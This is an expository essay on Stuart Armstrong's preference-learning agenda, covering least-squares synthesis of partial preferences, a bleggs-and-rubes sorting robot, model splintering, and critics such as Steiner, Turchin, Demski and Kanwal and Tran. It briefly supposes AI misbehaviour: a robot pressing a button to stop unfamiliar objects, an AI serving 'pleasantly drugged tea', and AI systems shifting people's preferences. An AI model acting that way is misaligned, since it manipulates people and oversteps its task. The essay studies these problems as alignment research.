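A short question doesn't always produce a partial preference. Armstrong imagined that the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral threatened a supposed piece of the True Cross. Ten firefighters could go in and save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all ten would die. He wrote that the relic was surely not what believers said it was, but that it was an important medieval object and millions of people would enjoy it in future. He considered a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths about as bad as one certain death. Firefighters accept such risks as part of the job, he reasoned, but they were probably young, with a lot of life to lose. He decided that the relic was not worth the risk, though a lower risk or a more valuable relic would have changed his mind.

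This answer isn't a judgement within any single mental model, so Armstrong does not count it as a partial preference. It combines many simple ones, such as valuing old objects and caring about the years a person would lose. The reasoning that connects them is a meta-preference, because it determines what he considers and what he ignores. A simple partial preference would be the flat reaction that no mere object is ever worth a life, or that something millions have worshipped is well worth ten lives. In each case the person forms one model and makes one comparison.

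The distinction limits what an AI can learn by asking more questions. If a person has compared A with B and B with D, their answer about A and D may just combine those two judgements.

### Why adding the preferences failed

In the smile example from *Toy model piece #2*, Armstrong added up weighted, normalised utilities. In *Toy model piece #5*, from September, he showed that this method fails on a small example with five partial preferences, all of weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D and B over E. Each preference adds ½ to the utility of the better world, subtracts ½ from that of the worse one, and adds nothing to the others.

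| World | Times preferred | Times rejected | Sum | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −½ | −1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | −½ | −1 |

Addition gives A and B the same score, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. B scores as high as A because the person also prefers B to D and E, which nobody has compared with A. If the person also preferred B to a sixth world F, B would score higher than A. Addition also counts the same judgement twice. If the only preferences are A over B and B over C, A scores 1 more than C. Adding a preference for A over C, which the first two already imply, doubles the gap to 2.

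Armstrong's new rule treats a partial preference's weight as a target for the gap in utility between the worlds it compares. If the only preference ranks H above G with weight *w*, then H should score *w* more than G. When targets conflict, the rule selects the utility function that minimises a total error, which Armstrong calls the energy. Each preference adds to the energy its weight multiplied by the average squared difference between the target gap and the actual gap, taken over all the pairs it compares.

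In the example every weight is 1 and every preference compares one pair, so this is ordinary least squares. Only the gaps matter, so set B to 0. D and E each appear in one comparison, which −1 satisfies exactly. A and C are in mirror-image positions around B, so if A scores *a*, C scores −*a*. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are both *a*, and the gap from A to C is 2*a*. The remaining energy is

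2(*a* − 1)² + (2*a* − 1)².

Its derivative is 12*a* − 8, which is zero when *a* = 2/3. A now ranks above B, and adding a preference for B over F would put F at −1 without moving anything else.

No utility function could have matched all five weights. The route from A to C through B gives a gap of 2, while the direct comparison gives 1. The rule spreads this discrepancy of 1 evenly, making two gaps a third too small and one a third too large. The commenter DavidHolmes had worked out the general condition in August, in the post *Categorial preferences and utility functions* (2019). A utility function can match all the stated strengths of preference only if they add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Armstrong described his optimisation as a way to get as close as possible to this when they don't.

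Under the new rule, the weight is both the size of a gap and the importance of getting it right. Armstrong recognised that these could differ in other agents but thought they generally go together in humans. They can differ in humans too. A person can be certain that ten pounds is slightly better than nine, and under the rule a vague but stronger feeling would override that certainty. The rule also averages judgements that agree. If two mental models rank the same two worlds the same way, with weights of 3 and 1, the best gap is 2.5, less than the 3 the first model would give alone. Averaging makes sense if the two judgements are rough measures of one feeling, but not if they are separate reasons for the same choice.

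Armstrong also needed a rule for worlds that no chain of comparisons connects. If the person's only preferences were for A over C and for B over D, nothing would determine how the first pair ranks against the second. Armstrong gave each connected group of worlds the same average utility. He kept least squares when he simplified the scheme in *A possible preference algorithm* (2021).

### A robot that sorts eggs and cubes

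*Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, combines these parts. A robot works for a thousand timesteps in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt. The belt brings in "bleggs" (blue eggs) and "rubes" (red cubes), moves them one square to the right each timestep, and eventually carries them out of the room for good. Armstrong imagines that someone trained the robot sloppily and left it with many overlapping models of its job. For rubes, it prefers the rube bin to the blegg bin, the rube bin to the floor, the floor to the blegg bin, and the floor to the belt. Its preferences about bleggs mirror these but are weaker. It also dislikes any object moving to the right on the belt.

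In this example with invented weights, each of the three preferences about rubes and bins has a weight of 3, and the preference for the floor over the belt has a weight of 0.5. For bleggs, each weight is lowered by 1.5, so the bin preferences fall to 1.5 and the preference for the floor over the belt disappears, since a weight cannot be negative. Each step to the right on the belt is worse by 0.1. The bin preferences form the same triangle as A, B and C, so the gaps are two-thirds of the weights.

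| Where the object is | Rube | Blegg |
|---|---|---|
| In the rube bin | 2 | −1 |
| On the floor | 0 | 0 |
| In the blegg bin | −2 | 1 |
| On the belt, from left to right | All roughly −0.5 | 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Carried out of the room | Lower still | −0.2 |

A blegg at the left end of the belt scores higher than one on the floor, even though the robot dislikes every movement along the belt. One would expect values of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 along the belt, then −0.4 for leaving the room. Armstrong found the same oddity in his own figures. He explained that the robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg anywhere else, so the two groups get the same average, and the left end of the belt has to be positive to balance the right. This rarely affects what the robot does, because it can lift objects off the belt while they remain in the room. At the thousandth timestep, though,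 it would count a blegg at the left end of the belt as better than one on the floor, even though none of its models contains that judgement.

The robot also has two meta-preferences, each with a weight of 0.6: that only preferences involving the bins should matter, and that it should treat rubes and bleggs alike. The first reduces the weights of the belt preferences to zero, which removes the odd belt values. The second moves the bin weights towards their midpoint of 2.25, from 3 down to 2.4 for rubes and from 1.5 up to 2.1 for bleggs. A correctly sorted rube is then worth 1.6 and a correctly sorted blegg 1.4. The two values would be equal if the second meta-preference had a weight of at least 0.75.

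The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, and it might also have a meta-preference that judgements that vary more should count for less in the synthesis. Armstrong suggests subtracting the standard deviation of each weight before combining them. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for every weight, the values of sorting a rube and a blegg fall to 1.4 and 1.2. The final values are a weighted average of the old and new ones, with the old values weighted by the standard method's default weight and the new values by the weight of this meta-preference. If the two weights are equal, the final values are 1.5 and 1.3.

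Armstrong then adds a second robot to illustrate identity preferences. Before the job starts, the first robot says it doesn't mind which of them does the sorting. Halfway through, it cares a great deal about contributing at least as much as the other. If it has a strong meta-preference for following its later judgements, the synthesis uses the later attitude, even if the robot wrongly predicts that it still won't mind.

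The robot has more options with an unfamiliar object such as a purple cube. It could ignore the cube, reward itself for sorting it in proportion to how rube-like it is, or use the two spare bins for in-between objects. A purple icosahedron is midway between the two kinds in colour, but it counts as closer to a rube if the robot's next strongest association with rubes is sharp edges. If objects arrive that resemble neither kind, a robot that cares only about sorting can ignore them, but one that still has its belt preferences might press a button to stop them coming, since any of them might partly count as a rube and lower the robot's reward on its way out.

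### Good worlds and bad worlds with the same average

In July, a commenter had found a more serious version of the conveyor-belt problem. Suppose someone thinks that more social connection is better once everyone has food, water and shelter, and that anyone in extreme poverty is better off in a country with a good safety net. Each preference ranks its own chain of worlds. No world belongs to both chains, so the utilities in each chain average zero. With three levels in each chain, the utilities are −2, 0 and 2. Extreme poverty with the best safety net therefore scores 2, while a world that meets everyone's needs but has little social connection scores −2.

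Armstrong replied that the person would have a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met, and that these were only pieces of the total utility. Under the September rule, that third preference determines every score in the example. If it places the middle comfortable world 10 above the middle poor one, the comfortable worlds score 3, 5 and 7, and the poor ones −7, −5 and −3. But the whole chain's position depends on this one comparison, so misjudging it would misplace every world in the chain. Armstrong also assumed that the connecting preference exists. Almost anyone has it for poverty, but the robot had none for bleggs on the belt, and people may have none for the unfamiliar worlds that U_H also has to rank.

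Another reader asked under *Toy model piece #5* why unconnected groups should have equal averages. Armstrong answered that no information distinguished them, and he also pointed to the effect of adding a utility that does. Equal averages are convenient then, because the new utility alone decides which group is better on average. Until such a utility is added, though, equal averages commit an AI to trading off worlds in one group against worlds in the other at rates the person never gave.

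### Copies that differ by one atom

The averages also depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. DavidHolmes considered two unconnected chains, A < B < C < D and X < Y < Z. The July method gives the first chain utilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the second −2, 0 and 2, so D beats Z. If we add two copies of X, each differing by the position of a single atom and each very slightly worse than the last, the second chain has five worlds with utilities from −4 to 4. Z then beats D, even though nothing the person cares about has changed.

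Armstrong replied that all the comparisons within one partial preference have the same strength, because they come from one mental model. The tiny preferences among the copies would belong to a separate partial preference with a very low weight, and D would still rank above Z. DavidHolmes asked whether this only postponed the work until the preferences were combined, and Armstrong agreed that it did. At that time he still combined them by adding. The main preference doesn't include the copies, so they get about 0 while X gets −2, and X ranks well below two worlds that the person considers slightly worse than it.

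Least squares corrects that by keeping the copies very close to X. But the copies still drag down the average of their chain, which the rule then raises to match the other chain. If the gaps between X, Y and Z are still 2 and there are four near-copies as well as X itself, restoring the average to zero lifts Z to about 3.14, and Z again ranks above D at 3. DavidHolmes had raised this worry too, although he thought Armstrong's choice was probably the best available if the result had to be a utility function. His own post shows that with stated strengths and every world connected, the utility function is unique apart from its zero and its scale, but each additional unconnected group adds a free choice about where to place that group.

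Knowing the strengths would at least keep trivial differences from counting as much as large ones within a chain. A commenter on *Full toy model for preference learning* doubted that people can report them accurately, because people have trouble using a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and may not notice their mistakes. The commenter wanted a model of humans that could learn about such errors from something other than people's answers to questions.

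## From 2019 to 2026: objections to the whole approach and later work

The readers who corrected Armstrong's toy models mostly accepted his plan to collect and combine partial preferences, but others disagreed with his starting point.

### Hand-designed parts

Charlie Steiner liked the June 2019 agenda better than most proposals for teaching an AI human values, but it reminded him of early image recognition, which relied on hand-designed features until much larger models with far more computing power replaced them. Armstrong's levels of meta-preferences and rules for combining them looked similarly hand-designed to Steiner. He would have dropped some of them and let a large model find its own steps.

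Later developments have supported Steiner's view of the training method. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, reports that developers now train models on preferences that come from people or from other language models, partly by ranking and comparing. But larger models and more computing power don't remove the need for the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be unavoidable.

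Steiner also saw a danger in pure prediction. Human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics. An AI scored on predicting people will, with enough computing power, predict them better by modelling something closer to cells, and "she wants to go home" doesn't appear in a model like that. Also training it on human text would not help in the long run, he argued, because it would eventually model the text in the same way. Language models have so far done better than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that language models seem to learn how people use evaluative words by imitating human text, and may approximate what many of those words mean. This doesn't refute Steiner's argument, which concerns the limit of very large resources.

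He suspected that most of the difficulty lay in eliciting the preferences. The AI has to extract both a judgement and the mental model in which the person made it, which requires interpreting people much as they interpret one another. This is a fair criticism of the toy models, which all start from a finished list of partial preferences, although Armstrong himself thought that finding the judgements mattered more than combining them.

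Steiner trusted the meta-preferences least. People often recommend ways of reasoning about values that would be disastrous if an AI followed them, so each added level of reasoning worried him more. He thought Armstrong needed meta-preferences only because the synthesis collects judgements one at a time, with no overall model of the person to make them consistent. Armstrong's weights limit the damage from a weakly held meta-preference, but not from a foolish one that someone holds strongly. A learned model of the whole person has a drawback too, as one reader suggested by asking Steiner whether people who readily reject values imposed by others would accept values from a model they couldn't understand.

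### Where to draw the box

A commenter on another of Armstrong's posts imagined a solution without any list of preferences. A program would search a detailed physical simulation for subsystems that behave roughly like agents. For each one, it would return an approximate utility function and the range of conditions in which that function applies. The fitting would deal with contradictions and gaps automatically. The commenter thought the hard part was deciding where to draw a box around a subsystem, and in what sense the thing inside it has preferences. The commenter added that once someone has worked that out, "preferences" may no longer be a useful concept.

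The range of conditions is much like Armstrong's normal range for background variables. But if the program looks for whatever a person's behaviour maximises, it will return walking for the woman who would rather run home but always walks. To return running, it has to leave her tiredness outside the box, and physics doesn't determine where the box should end. The program might also return her appetite, her whole body and the company she works for as separate agents. Somebody would then have to choose among them or combine them, which the proposal was supposed to avoid.

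A reply to this comment went further and called preferences, as people usually model them, a complex illusion produced by some simpler operation. A comment under Armstrong's post on one-step hypotheticals similarly held that nothing in the human mind is a preference. Gordon Worley developed this view in January 2020. He argued that some process in the brain produces decisions and that preferences are statistical regularities in those decisions, whereas people usually think that preferences produce decisions. On this view, if Ana drinks tea on 70 mornings out of 100, her preference for tea summarizes that fact and doesn't cause it. Worley pointed out that animals make decisions whether or not they know anything about their preferences.

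Worley's best guess was that the process runs on valence, roughly how good or bad something feels. His follow-up, *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), looks for the mechanism in neurons, but acknowledges that many poorly understood layers separate neurons from values. A commenter objected that neither decisions nor preferences come first. The commenter argued that the decision process and a person's values may be one event described at two levels, like the movement of charge in a computer and the video game it is running. Worley largely agreed, but he still expected an AI that optimised for the higher-level description to exploit the places where that description fits badly.

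Armstrong can accept that preferences are not a natural category, because he presented his definition as a choice to count judgements, not regularities in behaviour. But symbol grounding only works if brains contain mental models whose parts an AI can identify. Worley's alternative of aligning an AI with the whole decision process includes too much, such as the tiredness that keeps her walking.

### Twenty theories and a cup of tea

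Turchin, who had raised the tea-or-coffee objection, also asked why an AI should use Armstrong's theory of the mind. He had listed about twenty theories of human values from AI safety researchers alone, and an AI could learn values under any of them. A Freudian theory, with a libido, an ego and a superego, might lead to different values from a theory built on mental models. Both could be internally consistent, so Turchin wanted support for Armstrong's theory from psychology and neuroscience. He also wanted some kind of test, perhaps a game that would let people see what could go wrong.

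Armstrong agreed that the theories could lead to different outcomes, but asked whether either would be "dramatically wrong". He said the procedure has many free choices and aims only for an acceptable result. That is a reasonable answer for a detail like the exact formula for a smooth minimum, but a choice that avoids disaster can still matter a great deal. One acceptable theory might send Ana to live by the sea, and another might send her inland. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, treats every technical choice in preference learning as a choice about fairness. For example, the method for selecting questions determines who gets asked. Armstrong's answer also assumes that somebody can recognise a dramatically wrong result, and Turchin complained that nobody had a test for that.

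Turchin also worried that reading mental models from a brain might take very advanced technology, and that an AI with that technology could be dangerous before it had learned what people want. He thought it safer to extract human norms from existing writing. He suspected that his own utility function was fragile, grotesque and underdefined, and he didn't need an AI to know all of it. He wanted an AI that followed society's codified norms and brought him tea when he asked, without killing his cat or filling the universe with teapots.

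Armstrong replied that U_H would in practice amount to much the same thing. People like having their orders obeyed, so the AI would do something else only if it were very sure that this was clearly better. He joked that it might serve pleasantly drugged tea. That example somewhat supports Turchin, because a norm against drugging people rules it out immediately, while an AI following U_H has to weigh the pleasure against everything else the person wants.

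### When Yugoslavia broke up

Armstrong posted *A possible preference algorithm*, his simplified version of the scheme, in April 2021. By then he was mostly working on a more general problem, which he had described in August 2020. In the slide talk *"Generalised" models*, he gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences are strong but underdefined. While Yugoslavia existed, this person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia at once. When the country broke up, the person had to choose between them, and the earlier preferences didn't determine how.

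Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when a change in someone's model of the world makes the concepts behind their goal stop working. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept across such a change, and it becomes *value extrapolation* when someone's values depend on the concept. He discussed both at length in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview he gave after moving from Oxford to the company Aligned AI. A concept may have one clear successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newtonian physics, or several, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity and to the study of how heat feels.

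In the talk, a model consists of features, a set of environments (combinations of values for those features) and a probability distribution *Q* over the environments. A relation *r* links each environment in the old model to those it could correspond to in the new one. For every set *A* of old environments and every set *B* of new ones, the probabilities must satisfy

*Q*₀(*A*) ≤ *Q*₁(*r*(*A*)) and *Q*₁(*B*) ≤ *Q*₀(*r*⁻¹(*B*)).

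Suppose the old model describes a gas only by its pressure, which is high with probability 0.3. The new model also identifies the gas, and assigns probability 0.2 to high-pressure nitrogen and 0.1 to high-pressure oxygen. These add up to 0.3, so the new model refines the old one without contradicting it. But if someone valued "high-pressure gas", the formulas don't show whether that person cares about nitrogen, oxygen or both. Armstrong told AXRP that he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

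In June 2019 the synthesis had to rank every possible world. With splintering, an AI can extend a person's values only as far as each new change requires, moving from one imperfect model to another. For example, nobody has to settle the ethics of willing slaves unless someone creates them. The approach also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The AI can ask people about a clear preference it hasn't yet learned, but further questions won't produce a settled preference where people have none.

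An AI can't always stay in familiar situations, however. Its actions might determine which of two new AI designs somebody deploys, when either would lead to a world that nobody has experienced. Small extensions can also add up, as they did for Armstrong's imaginary altruist who ended up caring about rocks.

### Smiling faces and the word "happy"

Armstrong's company tested concept extrapolation on pictures. In the training images, smiling people have "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". A program can learn the labels from either the face or the word. When it is then given a smiling face marked "sad", it should detect that its original goal is now ambiguous and produce both interpretations.

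The candidate meanings depend on the new data. On AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, where both are always 0 or both are always 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also be enough to predict the label. The program has no basis for separating top from bottom until it gets images with a 0 above a 1. Armstrong thought that getting the right meaning onto the list of candidates was harder than choosing it. He regarded asking a human to choose as a stopgap for present systems.

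For later systems, Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes using people's meta-preferences, such as a liking for consistency or respect for the individual. Where these still allow several extensions, the AI should take a conservative mix and accept that there is nothing more to learn. One version adds the logarithms of the candidate values. Suppose an AI divides its resources between making people happy, with share *x*, and making videos of happy people, with share 1 − *x*. If it considers the first reading three times as plausible, it maximises

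3 log *x* + log(1 − *x*),

which gives three-quarters of the resources to people. Simply adding 3*x* and 1 − *x* would give them everything. So the mix protects against choosing the wrong reading, but here it spends a quarter of the resources on videos that probably nobody wanted.

Armstrong thought that human values had no true essence for extrapolation to uncover. He compared extrapolation to the way "all men are created equal" eventually led to votes for women, which the people who wrote it had not intended. In his account, people built legal equality out of many inconsistent feelings about fairness, and they might have built something else.

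### A longer blockchain every day

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, pointed out that the world is always changing in ways nobody has seen before. For example, the blockchain, Bitcoin's record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. Suppose Filan has always wanted a higher bank balance. This preference could be extended so that he always wants a higher balance, or so that he wants a lower one once the blockchain reaches a certain length. Both extensions fit everything he has done so far, and a conservative mix of them doesn't help, because after that point no outcome is good under both.

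Armstrong accepted that mixing doesn't really work for directly opposed values. But he thought that a real reversal would leave some trace in what a person said or did beforehand, and that without one the AI should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore the theory that emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Filan asked how a program would know to do this. Armstrong suggested that the strange extensions would tend to cancel out, because for each one that removes a value, another doubles it. If the present strength of a value is 1, extensions giving 0, 1 and 2 average 1. But Filan's pair, 1 and −1, averages 0, so the AI would give the value no weight. The result depends on which extensions are on the list and how likely the AI considers each of them.

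Armstrong then gave other reasons to rule out a reversal. Human values in general don't suddenly reverse, and most people would say they don't want theirs to. He cited his earlier proof that observations cannot establish values without further assumptions, so using what people say requires an assumption about how their statements relate to their values. Filan had in effect found a new version of the walk home, in which a minus sign again fits all the evidence and only a normative assumption rules it out.

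### Leaving the gaps open

Others doubted that an AI needs a number for every world in the first place. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), by Abram Demski, began as a thought about Armstrong's agenda. Demski draws on a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns values to events and need not consider complete worlds at all. If *A* and *B* cannot both happen, the value of getting one or the other is

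*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

A picnic with a 75 per cent chance of staying dry (worth 8) and a 25 per cent chance of rain (worth 0) is therefore worth 6, and the calculation doesn't require unrelated facts such as Sweden's GDP. This approach fits partial preferences well because people do judge events. But according to a critical review of the post, Demski doesn't explain what language describes the events or how the agent should revise its values as it learns. The framework also requires the values to be coherent, which people's judgements usually are not.

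Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to building an account of human values from preferences. A preference records that one option is better than another but not why, so it gives little guidance about new options. In their account, a person first evaluates the options by several separate values, then brings those values onto a common scale where possible, and finally decides. Sometimes there is no common scale. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedoms may have no preference either way. Armstrong's weights would still produce an answer, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave the two options unranked.

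They also respond to Armstrong and Mindermann's result by proposing that an AI should assume people make sensible use of limited time and thought. This assumption would count strongly against the theory that the woman walking home is trying to do what she likes least. It is still normative, and they recommend it partly because it treats people as rational creatures who make mistakes.

Their main proposal, which resembles Turchin's, is that an AI should follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A general-purpose assistant should try to meet the ideal of a good assistant. This avoids having to construct U_H, but it doesn't avoid splintering, because people know what a good human assistant does but have much less idea what a good assistant would do if it were far more capable than anyone it worked for. Armstrong told AXRP that extending the concept of a good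 assistant in this way was a case of concept extrapolation.

### Preferences that change during the conversation

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that an AI affects people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it to. They cite evidence that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and that preferences vary with whether people choose, rate or price the options. These experiments support Turchin's suspicion that even Armstrong's short first questions can create preferences.

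Kanwal and Tran therefore include preferences in the system that the AI influences. At each step, the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs depend on what the AI did before and how it presented it. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole period, within constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences, a term they take from a 2022 paper that Armstrong co-wrote. The designers choose these constraints, whereas Armstrong's meta-preferences belong to the person. One constraint requires that the person, looking back at the end, not wish things had gone differently. Another forbids the AI from worsening factual errors that shape what the person wants.

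Another constraint limits influence by comparing the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Suppose Ana's liking for long books would have stayed at 7 out of 10, but a recommender system lowers it to 6.8, 6.6 and 6.4 over three months. The gaps of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1.2, which exceeds a total limit of 1 in the third month. Kanwal and Tran also limit each gap, which is meant to control the speed of change. As written, this limits only the distance from the baseline, so if it allows a gap of 0.6 in the third month, it would also allow that gap in the first.

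The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. If someone is becoming addicted to gambling, an AI that keeps them close to where they would have been without it protects the addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that an AI may have to intervene in such cases, and that their mathematics cannot determine which changes in a person are improvements. Armstrong had the same difficulty in 2019, when he could not yet distinguish moral improvement from drift.
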